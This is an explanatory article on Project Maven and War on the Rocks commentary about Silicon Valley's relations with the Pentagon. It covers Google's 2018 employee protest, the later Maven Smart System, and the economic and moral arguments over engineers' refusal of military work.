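# War on the Rocks on Project Maven and Silicon Valley's relations with the Pentagon

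## Project Maven, the Google protest and the magazine

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to military data, at first to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the program but decided in 2018 to leave it, after thousands of its employees protested. Writers in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine of commentary on national security, disagree about what that episode meant and about the terms on which technology companies should work for the Pentagon. Most of them are outside contributors, so their arguments are their own and not the magazine's.

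### The magazine

Ryan Evans started War on the Rocks in 2013 as a podcast. He had worked at Washington think tanks and, in Afghanistan, for a US Army program that sent people with social science training to help brigades understand local society. The website launched on 8 July 2013, according to *War on the Rocks 1st Anniversary Note* (Evans, 2014). It opened with a book review by Admiral James Stavridis, a former NATO commander, and a short note by Evans on realism in foreign policy.

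Evans told Nieman Lab in 2017 that he had grown tired of young commentators writing about countries they had never visited, while the officers and officials he knew shared their knowledge only over drinks. So the site's contributors are serving officers, veterans, current and former officials, and scholars. Evans wanted "the right eyeballs" rather than the most. He estimated that about 40 percent of readers were current or former members of the military, and said the rest were civilian officials, defense contractors, graduate students, academics and some journalists. He said a big part of the mission was to influence senior people in government. His list doesn't include software engineers, so an essay telling Google's employees that they were wrong probably reached few of them.

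Evans raised $4,400 for War on the Rocks in a first crowdfunding campaign, then $60,000 in another in 2015, along with $100,000 in seed money. By 2017, about 900 members were paying $4.99 a month or $50 a year. In 2019 Harshaw, in *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security*, praised the site for carrying no ads, which kept it clear of conflicts of interest in a field full of powerful contractors. But the magazine now sells advertising on its podcasts, which have up to 100,000 listeners an episode according to its *Advertising* page, and its *Events and Sponsorships* page invites companies to co-brand events and content.

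War on the Rocks opened its defense technology section, Cogs of War, on 3 June 2025 with money from Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and Pentagon contractor. Evans (2025) wrote in *Introducing Cogs of War* that the magazine "retains ultimate editorial control". A year later, the section's executive editor, Panter (2026), acknowledged in *Cogs of War Turns One* that there had been early worries it might promote narrow interests. Panter replied that its contributors had included computer scientists, engineers, patent lawyers, startup founders and executives from the largest defense contractors, and that outside experts reviewed the articles. Although that range is real, founders and executives who write about how the Pentagon should buy technology often have something to sell it. Panter warned in the same piece that claims in this field can obscure financial incentives.

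### How Project Maven worked

The Pentagon had more video than its analysts could watch. Its drones recorded hours of footage on every mission, and the situation on the ground could change before anyone had finished watching it. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, said analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane administrative tasks. An analyst who noticed something usually typed it into a spreadsheet, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

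Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to field software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team was to integrate this software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It had six members at the start, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

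Most of the labor came before the software analyzed any new footage. Analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the Pentagon's stored imagery, and a data-labeling company helped the workforce tag what was in it. Developers could then train neural networks, programs that learn to classify an unfamiliar object by its resemblance to labeled examples. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports that Marine Col. Drew Cukor, who ran the team, told a 2017 conference that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects that were especially important in the fight against ISIS.

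The trained model processed drone video and marked anything it classified as one of the objects it was trained to detect, such as a car, a building or a person. A human analyst then reviewed the marked items and passed on what was useful. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

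The first field trial took place in the Middle East in late 2017, using video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, UAS Vision reported, the software was identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, the figure was around 80 percent. Roughly one identification in five was still wrong, so the analyst's check remained very important.

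### What Google supplied

Google signed its contract in September 2017. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the deal ran through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, and this arrangement obscured Google's role from the public.

Accounts differ on what Google provided. In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that disclosed the contract, Conger and Cameron quoted Google as saying that it was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, in a pilot project to help recognize objects in unclassified data. Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Employees who opposed the contract described a more substantial "customized AI surveillance engine" that detected vehicles,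 tracked their movements and reported the results to the Pentagon. Internal emails support their description. Google put at least 10 employees on the project and sought security authorizations for further government work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Providing a library that anyone can download would not require that many employees, so the opponents' description looks closer to the truth, though the documents that would settle the question are not public.

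The software was "non-offensive" in the sense that it neither flew drones nor fired missiles, but the military used drone video to decide what to bomb. The Intercept reported that Google's team was helping analysts interpret imagery from a fleet of 1,100 drones in order to better target strikes on ISIS, and the Pentagon had already announced that analysts were using Project Maven for such strikes. The same code could also save American lives. C4ISRNet pointed out that better image processing might help a patrol avoid an ambush, or show when an enemy camp is thinly guarded and open to attack. Because Google had built on open-source software, it could not easily write limits into the product, and the Pentagon could keep refining the model as it chose.

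### The protest

Google employees discussed the project widely in late February 2018, after someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo made it public on 6 March. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not operate drones or launch weapons.

That did not satisfy them. On 4 April, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Global News published the full text in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The signatories demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". They based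 their case on moral responsibility and on the company's reputation and ability to recruit.

The number of signatures later passed 4,000. More than 1,000 academics backed a second petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Attempts to spread the refusal to other companies drew much less support. In mid-April the Tech Workers Coalition asked employees of Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to make sure their companies did not take on the work, but C4ISRNet found only 300 names on that petition some weeks later. In May about a dozen Google employees resigned. Their reasons ranged from ethical objections to a lack of transparency, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), which cited Gizmodo. One of them complained about how the company was treating people's concerns.

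On Friday 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Employees had asked for immediate cancellation, but Google let the contract run out and kept working on the project for another nine months. It also still wanted the Pentagon as a customer, and Greene's division was then pursuing JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

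The value of Project Maven itself is less certain. Google told employees that the deal was worth only $9 million, while Engadget, citing emails obtained by Gizmodo, put it at around $15 million. Executives hoped for far more. According to leaks reported by The Intercept (2019), they thought it could bring in $250 million a year and lead to other defense contracts. By either count, Google gave up little immediate revenue, though possibly much more in the long run.

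The employees' second demand had its answer on 7 June, when Google published its AI Principles. The document has seven objectives for AI applications, among them social benefit, safety testing and accountability to people, followed by four kinds of work the company would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
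- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything built for a purpose that breaks broadly recognized rules of international law or human rights.

In the next paragraph Google promised to continue working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's list of refusals was much narrower than the ban on "warfare technology" that the employees had wanted. C4ISRNet read the weapons clause as the only firm refusal and the others as open to interpretation. The list may not have ruled out Project Maven, whose software sorted images for an analyst and injured nobody directly. Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges on 4 February 2025, TechRadar reports.

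Google's exit from Project Maven in March 2019 was only partial. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over and would use ordinary Google Cloud computing for some of the workload. Walker distinguished this basic service from Google's AI products and said Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The Intercept, which obtained the email, could not learn from Google which tasks its servers would support or how Google would earn money from them.

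### What stayed secret

In September 2017 Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, wrote to colleagues about "the need to keep Google under the radar". Black was worried that journalists might use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. A reporter for The Intercept did use the act to request documents on Project Maven's use of Google technology, and the Pentagon replied that it had found 5,000 pages and would release none of them.

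The Pentagon withheld the documents under an exemption for "critical infrastructure security information", which the law defines largely in terms of physical hazards such as explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. In a December 2018 memo justifying the exemption's use, Lisa Hershman, a senior Pentagon official, argued that any information about the project, alone or combined, could reveal weak points in the Pentagon's approach to AI to an adversary and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, who directed the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, doubted that everything in the 5,000 pages had to be withheld.

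As a result, outsiders cannot check the central factual claims on either side. The Pentagon has not published the 38 classes of objects or the software's rate of false positives, meaning how often it flagged something that was not there. The 80 percent figure from the field trial does not give that rate. It is also unknown whether Google understood its work as "non-offensive" when it signed. Both the writers who called the protest naive and the employees who called the project lethal relied on a few press statements and leaked emails.

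### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven continued after Google left. In June 2018 the Pentagon announced a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that would take over the project. By early 2019 The Intercept had linked it to Anduril Industries, a defense startup. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that the Pentagon was dividing the project among different offices in 2022, a process Congress had held back.

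Project Maven's main descendant is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir. The protesting employees had named Palantir, along with Raytheon and General Dynamics, as the kind of company Google would become if it kept the contract. Detecting objects in drone video is now one of the platform's many functions. It combines those detections with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data to give commanders a single picture of operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, more than 80 times the higher estimate of what Google's deal was worth. This comparison indicates little beyond scale, because the ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under the contract, not the amount it has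 paid.

The number of people using the system rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. He did not say how many of those targets the software had found, how closely people had reviewed them, or how many were mistakes.

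In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that the system become a program of record, with a settled place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by September it was also supporting logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every level of its covered commands. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer when Vincent asked what prompted the expansion and what the contract was worth.

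## The view that the rift is about money

Eight months after Google said it would leave Project Maven, Olney (2019) argued in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral* that technology companies stayed away from the Pentagon because it was a confusing, slow and risky customer. The moral objections of young engineers made for "catchy headlines", she wrote in War on the Rocks, but people had drawn the wrong lesson from the protest.

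Olney was a doctoral student at Stanford and chief executive of Geosite, a startup she founded because Navy special operations troops struggled to get and use geospatial data. She knew this market as a seller and stood to gain if the Pentagon became easier to sell to. Even so, she spent most of her time on energy industry customers, because that was where her company could grow.

Her evidence against a generational divide is weak, much weaker than the economic half of the essay. She helped teach a Stanford course on technology and national security that filled all 200 places every year, but students who choose such a course are not a fair sample of engineers. She also cited a Reagan Institute survey in which millennials trusted the military about as much as older people did, but someone can trust the military and still not want to write software that finds targets for it.

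### Why a startup avoids the Pentagon

Olney began with how a company finds out what the Pentagon wants to buy. She granted that layers of bureaucracy protect taxpayers from waste and corruption, but said they also make it hard to see what the Pentagon needs. By the time a request reaches commercial companies, it is a long document full of jargon on a website that only established defense contractors know how to use. A startup can't easily tell which office has the money, or whether any office needs its product.

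If the startup does find a buyer, it usually has to change the product, since the military's needs are often larger and more complex than those of commercial customers. The company can then find it hard to change direction again. Olney cited ongoing research by a Stanford colleague, Jason Rathje, showing that companies with Pentagon grants grew much more slowly than comparable companies without them. Her working hypothesis was that the grants had diverted these companies from their product plans. Slow growth could also lead companies to seek grants, since those struggling to find commercial customers have more reason to apply.

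Olney also wrote that venture investors give a startup at most 18 months to start earning revenue from customers, while the Pentagon might take two years to go from a first discussion to a signed contract. A startup that depended on that contract could run out of money six months before signing it.

Her last point is that the Pentagon offers few chances to make a sale. Geosite's first commercial market contained 20,000 businesses, while the Pentagon offered only a couple of opportunities a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10 percent chance of winning any one bid, and that the result of one bid doesn't affect the others. The chance of losing two bids is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the chance of making at least one sale is 19 percent. With fifty bids, that chance rises to over 99 percent.

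Larger contracts don't remove this risk. If each defense contract in the example were worth 25 times as much as a commercial sale, the two markets would offer the same revenue on average. But the company bidding for defense contracts would still have an 81 percent chance of earning nothing that year, which could put a startup out of business. Google could lose both bids and try again the next year. So this part of the argument is a much better explanation of why startups avoid the Pentagon than of why Google left.

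*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis in law (Bowne, 2023), provides the best independent support for Olney's account of companies that would like to sell to the Pentagon but find it too difficult. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies, who choose whether to bid. Bowne was a lawyer serving in the US military at the time, and executives with no interest in defense probably had less reason to take part. Those who did take part saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne counted among the most significant obstacles to working with it. They preferred contracts that they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on.

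### Was Google's decision economic?

Olney argued that an employee petition drove Google out of Project Maven because the contract was too small to be worth a "public relations fiasco". Google judges each product by its own returns, she wrote, so a fiscally responsible company would move on.

That sounds right for a contract worth $9 million or even $15 million. But according to the leaks about Google's forecasts, executives thought the work could eventually bring in $250 million a year. If they did, Google gave up much more than a small contract, and the protest must have mattered more than Olney allowed.

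She was more skeptical about JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract. Google's official explanation included ethical concerns like those over Project Maven, but Olney believed that Google would have stayed in the competition if it had thought it could beat Amazon, which had built the CIA's cloud. Her guess is reasonable, but she offered no inside evidence for it. Microsoft's employees also asked their company to drop its bid. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that Microsoft refused and won the contract in October 2019. So Amazon was beatable, although Google couldn't have known that a year earlier. Microsoft's decision also supports Olney's view, because it shows that protest alone didn't force a company out when the contract was large enough.

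A deeper problem with her reading of Project Maven is that the business risk that made the contract unattractive came from a moral protest. Employees objected to the work, their objection threatened Google's reputation and recruitment, and executives weighed that threat against the revenue. That last step was economic, but without the objection executives would have had no threat to weigh, and Google would probably have renewed the contract. It had already found a way through the procurement system, as a subcontractor, and it wanted more defense work. The same petition might also have failed against a contract worth a thousand times as much. Both the objection and the contract's small value seem to have been necessary for Google's exit, so "economic, not moral" is the wrong description.

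The two explanations call for different remedies. Olney welcomed smaller and simpler contracts, which let companies and the government limit their risks. Such contracts would help a startup like Geosite, but they would not have kept Google on Project Maven, because Google's employees objected to what the military would do with the software.

Two months after Olney's essay, Kuzma and Wester made a similar argument in *Economics Sure, but Don’t Forget Ethics with Artificial Intelligence*, a reply published in The Strategy Bridge, another online journal. Both were Navy officers who had worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. They agreed that the Pentagon had to make a better business case, but wrote that "the heart of the economic decision sits atop an ethical decision", which was whether AI experts should build products for war.

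Their argument depends on how scarce those experts were. Kuzma and Wester estimated that only a few thousand researchers worldwide could lead a new AI project, and said the largest technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars to hire and keep them. A company that loses such people also loses products and profits. Students at Stanford and other leading universities had already told Google that they wouldn't interview there unless it dropped Project Maven. The moral dispute also reached Clarifai, a much smaller AI company that was heavily involved in the project. Kuzma and Wester quoted a complaint that the work there had "damaged morale, complicated recruitment, and undermined trust".

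Kuzma and Wester also thought the Pentagon was already removing some of the barriers that Olney described. The Defense Innovation Unit had begun to publish its problems in plain language on accessible websites, instead of in requirements documents that could run to hundreds of pages. It signed companies through "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible, much faster than traditional defense contracts, and more protective of a company's intellectual property. Kuzma and Wester saw less concrete progress on ethics. They wanted the Pentagon to appoint expert advisers who could slow a project down, starting with uncontroversial work such as logistics and maintenance. Engineers would also start on harmless projects and slowly move toward image analysis and target classification. A skeptical engineer might object that the advisers would at first be unable to slow the projects that caused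 the protests.

### What engineers told researchers

Two surveys give some idea of how common these objections were in the years after the Google protest. Both are more than five years old, so they don't measure current opinion.

Aiken and her colleagues worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills in six American metropolitan areas, and 160 responded, a rate of 4 percent. A later CSET summary gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent. Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent neutral and just under a quarter negative.

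When Aiken and colleagues offered a list of possible downsides of Pentagon projects, respondents most often chose discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work. They chose paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing less often. People who already felt positive about such projects worried more about clearances and a lack of resources, which only 6 percent of the negative group chose. Practical barriers of the kind Olney described therefore mattered most to people with little moral objection.

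The researchers also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one imaginary contract. Eighty-six percent were willing to work on a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42 percent for a project to give American soldiers augmented reality headsets for combat. Only 19 people read that combat version, and eight of them were willing to work on it. Respondents who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it or raise their concerns with a superior. Very few considered resigning or protesting in public, which makes what happened at Google look unusual.

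RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran a larger survey from December 2020 to April 2021 of 1,178 software engineers at major Silicon Valley companies, at defense contractors and among the alumni of leading computer science departments. Its main conclusion, as reported by ExecutiveGov (2022), was that no unbridgeable gap separated the Pentagon from Silicon Valley. Engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as disaster relief, supply chains and the interception of unmanned weapons, and their discomfort centered on lethal force. About one-third of those at the big software companies were uneasy about lethal uses, according to the RAND findings reproduced in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page from Argentina's defense university, UNDEF. CSET's summary adds that 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force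 unsupervised.

RAND's response rate was only 1.1 percent, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. A larger sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Aiken and colleagues tested for one form of this bias by removing references to national defense from some of their invitations, and the response rate barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the people who ignored the invitations agreed with those who replied.

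Taken at face value, the surveys support Olney against the claim that engineers in general refused military work, but they don't show that money explains the rift. Google's protesters didn't need a majority, because a project is in trouble if a quarter of a company's AI staff object to it and the company can't easily replace them. The surveys also measured employees' attitudes, while Olney was explaining companies' decisions.

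Olney was also too quick to dismiss culture. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) compared the language of official documents from the Pentagon and from technology companies. The two sides differed most on sense of duty and widely on hierarchy, but relatively little on market values, such as an emphasis on competition and results. Official documents show how an organization wants its members to behave, which may not be how they do behave. Still, if money were all that separated the two sides, we would expect a different pattern.

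In a more recent survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. When their applications conflicted with their stated values, many said that they needed the money or that every employer was unethical in some way. One wrote that they "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". The sample is too small to represent all students, but the responses suggest that financial concerns can outweigh moral objections for individual engineers as well as for companies. Students looking for a first job have much less bargaining power than the senior engineers who signed the Google letter.

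The public shares some of the unease about weapons. In a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, 49 percent supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21 percent favored deploying them, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

### What happened when the money arrived

If Olney was right, better-paid defense work should have attracted more companies, and it has. Quartz reported that the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies awarded major technology firms contracts worth as much as $53 billion between 2019 and 2022. The figure comes from *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, González's report for Brown University's Costs of War project. Like the ceiling on Palantir's contract, the $53 billion is a maximum, not the amount paid. Still, the large companies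 were clearly willing to sell to the military in the years just after the Google protest. The total is much weaker evidence about the startups at the center of Olney's essay.

Better evidence on startups comes from a 2026 review in Reason of Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death*. The review quotes the venture capitalist Clayton Williams on the drone companies in his portfolio. Five years earlier, they had all been delivery companies trying to sell to Walmart. Now they put the military first, and it supplies 90 percent of their revenue. Defense work did divert these companies from their commercial products, as Olney had warned it would. But they moved because the defense market had become the better one, as an economic explanation predicts.

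The Pentagon is also buying more from AI companies. In 2025 it signed $200 million deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of Pentagon personnel using AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Demand is high, but that doesn't show that small companies now find it easier to win contracts. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, expects the newer military technology companies to join the Pentagon's top contractors within several years. It also points to their outsized influence in the Trump administration, so political access may explain some of their success.

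Companies can also ignore protest more easily now. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google kept its 2026 agreement on classified AI work despite a staff letter with around a thousand signatures. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. Google's decision fits Olney's theory that a company should give way less often when a protest harms it less, but it doesn't show that engineers have stopped objecting. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic, which already had one of the $200 million deals, refused the Pentagon's new terms in 2026.

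## Whether engineers are right to refuse military work

Money explains much of what the companies did, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should write software that finds targets. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven made a moral argument. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine infantry officer and former Pentagon official, replied in War on the Rocks that their position was dangerous and hypocritical.

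### The engineers' case

The employees answered in their letter that Diane Greene's assurance that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications". They argued that once Google had delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They wrote, in the text Global News published, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part.

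The employees reasoned that people who build a tool share responsibility for the uses they can foresee, even if someone else decides on each use. This use was easy to foresee because the Pentagon had said it wanted the software for the campaign against ISIS. But sharing responsibility for an airstrike is a reason to refuse only if the strike is wrong. An engineer who thought the campaign was just, and that better software would spare bystanders, could accept this view of responsibility and still take the job.

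A former national security official suggested in Just Security's *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work* that the government may be obliged to use AI if it can reduce human error and so reduce civilian deaths. The official advised the protesters to contest the wars and the broad powers that presidents had held since September 2001, rather than the tool. That is reasonable advice, but engineers had far more influence over Google than over Congress, and they were free to press both.

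Critics also pointed to Google's size and reach. The philosopher Peter Asaro, writing with Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, asked whether a global company with access to billions of people's private lives should "bolster one country's military dominance". In *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, Asaro called on the company never to turn personal data into a weapon and asked its executives to support a treaty against autonomous weapons. Organizers of a tech workers' petition also objected to building offensive technology "for one country's military", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tech workers revolt*.

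Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that his company would not withhold technology from institutions "that we have elected in democracies". This is a good answer to an American user, who can vote against a war, but not to a user in Somalia or Pakistan, who has no vote in American elections and may live under the drones.

The worry about personal data was more speculative. Asaro wrote only that Google's contribution was "potentially" built in part on such data, and the known training material was the Pentagon's own imagery. *An open letter to tell Google to commit* (2018) raised the fear that Google might combine its users' data with military surveillance for targeted killing, but no public evidence shows that it did. The letter's warning that human review might not last was better founded. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Int'l Committee for Robot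 Arms Control writes letter* describes the technology as "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition".

Some engineers also complained that they had never chosen this work. Microsoft employees wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons" and wanted a say in how the company used what they built. Refusing to do military work oneself is different from wanting a say in what the company does. According to KQED, Liz O'Sullivan quit Clarifai over its military work and called herself a conscientious tech objector. The Google employees wanted their whole company to stop, including colleagues who were happy to continue.

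An engineer's right to refuse military work personally is easy to defend. Even Kuzma and Wester, who wanted more engineers to work with the Pentagon, thought the hesitations of those who refused should be "held in high esteem", because they could help the military avoid its worst mistakes. They recalled that Einstein regretted the atomic bomb and that the inventor of pepper spray regretted its use on protesters. It is harder to justify giving engineers a veto over everyone else's work. Their best reason for wanting one is that AI tools are general. Someone who improves a company's image recognition for shoppers may also be improving it for drones, so engineers can't be sure of avoiding military work by moving to another team.

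### Rivals and soldiers

Hoffman (2019), in *The Hypocrisy of the Techno-Moralists in the Coming Age of Autonomy*, called the protesters "techno-moralists" and thought they seemed naive or hypocritical. Most of the essay is about the consequences of refusal, and only the complaint about China is about consistency. He dated the protesters' letter a year too early, to 2017, but this doesn't affect his argument.

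Hoffman's main worry was that China and Russia would build military AI whatever American engineers did. Russia had already used ground robots in combat, and he thought the experience was valuable even though its Uran robotic tank had performed poorly. China was developing armed autonomous boats and recruiting talented students. He argued that if Americans held back, countries with fewer scruples would gain the advantage.

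But Hoffman also wrote that he did not believe China could take the lead in AI over the long term, because its centralized system and dependence on Western intellectual property would hold it back. He still expected China to become an AI superpower, so the concern remains, but it is harder to say how much harm American engineers' refusal would do.

Hoffman argued that without AI, American troops would take more risks in "dark, dangerous, and dirty environments", wars would last longer, and civilians might suffer too. He thought the country might also need a larger and more expensive conventional force. Soon after Google's withdrawal, Robert Work, the official who had founded Project Maven, said that the company should also consider the American lives AI could save, according to OODA Loop.

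All of this assumes that refusal would deny the Pentagon the technology, but Google's refusal didn't, because other companies took over and the project grew into the Maven Smart System. So Google's exit probably neither endangered many soldiers nor saved many people from airstrikes. Hoffman's prediction would come true only if most of the capable companies refused together. The engineers' argument about their own responsibility doesn't depend on stopping the project, but anyone who hoped the protest would prevent killing should be disappointed.

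The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, published a different reply to the Google letter: leading technology companies would inevitably be drawn into the world's conflicts. Google already hosted combat footage on YouTube. The prediction may be right, but hosting a video of a battle is very different from helping to find the next target, and a company can do the first without agreeing to the second.

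### What Pentagon policy requires

Hoffman also thought the protesters were worried about weapons the Pentagon had already decided not to build. He cited Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012. Hoffman summarized it as a policy that "requires a human to decide when to use lethal force".

The directive is weaker than that. The passage Hoffman quoted calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by releasing a weapon into an area and letting it choose what to hit there. The Pentagon decides which is appropriate. The directive requires senior officials to review weapons that choose their own targets, but doesn't ban them. Hoffman himself listed two exceptions to the rule, for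 autonomous cyber weapons and for systems that attack other autonomous systems.

A ban would not have resolved the protesters' objections, because Project Maven was not a weapon and left the decision to strike to people. The military could follow the directive and still give those people very little time to think. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who then directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said last year that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He also praised a targeting team of 20 people for outperforming a cell of 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided the work of checking 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

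Kuzma and Wester called the directive "a start, but only that". Their example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down a civilian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board, even though people were involved in the decision throughout.

Hoffman also relied on the efforts of Work and Gen. Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to keep Pentagon money away from lethal autonomy. But officials leave, as Work already had, and an engineer who has handed over software cannot enforce the policy. Google employees made this complaint again in 2026 about classified networks, where the company could not monitor how the military used its AI, according to The Next Web.

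Engineers therefore have to trust the Pentagon, and Hoffman suggested that the public already did. He wrote that in Pew polls, 80 percent of people trusted the military "to do the right thing with AI", while 45 percent trusted business leaders. Pew asked how much confidence people had in each group to act in the public interest, and its question did not mention AI. Business leaders are also a poor stand-in for technology companies. Kuzma and Wester cited research in which Americans trusted the military most, followed by Amazon and Google. An engineer cannot learn from either result whether the Pentagon deserves that trust.

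### The charge of hypocrisy

Hoffman used "hypocrisy" for two complaints. One was that the protesters claimed the moral high ground while putting American troops in danger. This repeats his argument about consequences, since people who sincerely expect their refusal to do good are at worst mistaken, not hypocritical.

The more serious complaint was about China. Hoffman warned of a backlash if the AI community "consciously aids the Chinese military but not the Defense Department, for a profit". Google left Project Maven while developing a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship, which led the investor Peter Thiel to call its behavior "seemingly treasonous", according to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Gen. Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that American companies in China had to host a Communist Party cell and that their intellectual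 property would end up with the Chinese military.

These facts count against Google's executives much more than against the engineers. Work had complained in 2018 about the lack of protest over Google's AI research in China, but that August, after the search project became public, about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the project. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes a New York Times report that engineers at several companies were asking about surveillance in China as well as military projects. An employee who opposed both was consistent, and although one who protested against Project Maven and then worked contentedly on the censored search engine would have more to explain, Hoffman didn't identify anyone who did. Google's AI Principles also ruled out weapons for any customer, including the Chinese military.

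An engineer could be right about Project Maven even if proven to be a hypocrite. Refusing both jobs would remove the inconsistency, but Hoffman would not prefer that.

Joyner and Bernius (2019), in *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley*, a reply to Hoffman and Dunford in Defense One, thought appeals to patriotism would fail. They traced Silicon Valley's distrust of the military to the counterculture of the 1970s and noted that many of its founders and executives were immigrants. Joyner was blunter in *Crowdsourcing*, on his own site, Outside the Beltway. He wrote that the engineers' behavior "shouldn't be surprising, much less viewed as hypocritical", because they had little loyalty to the country, though he denied calling them disloyal.

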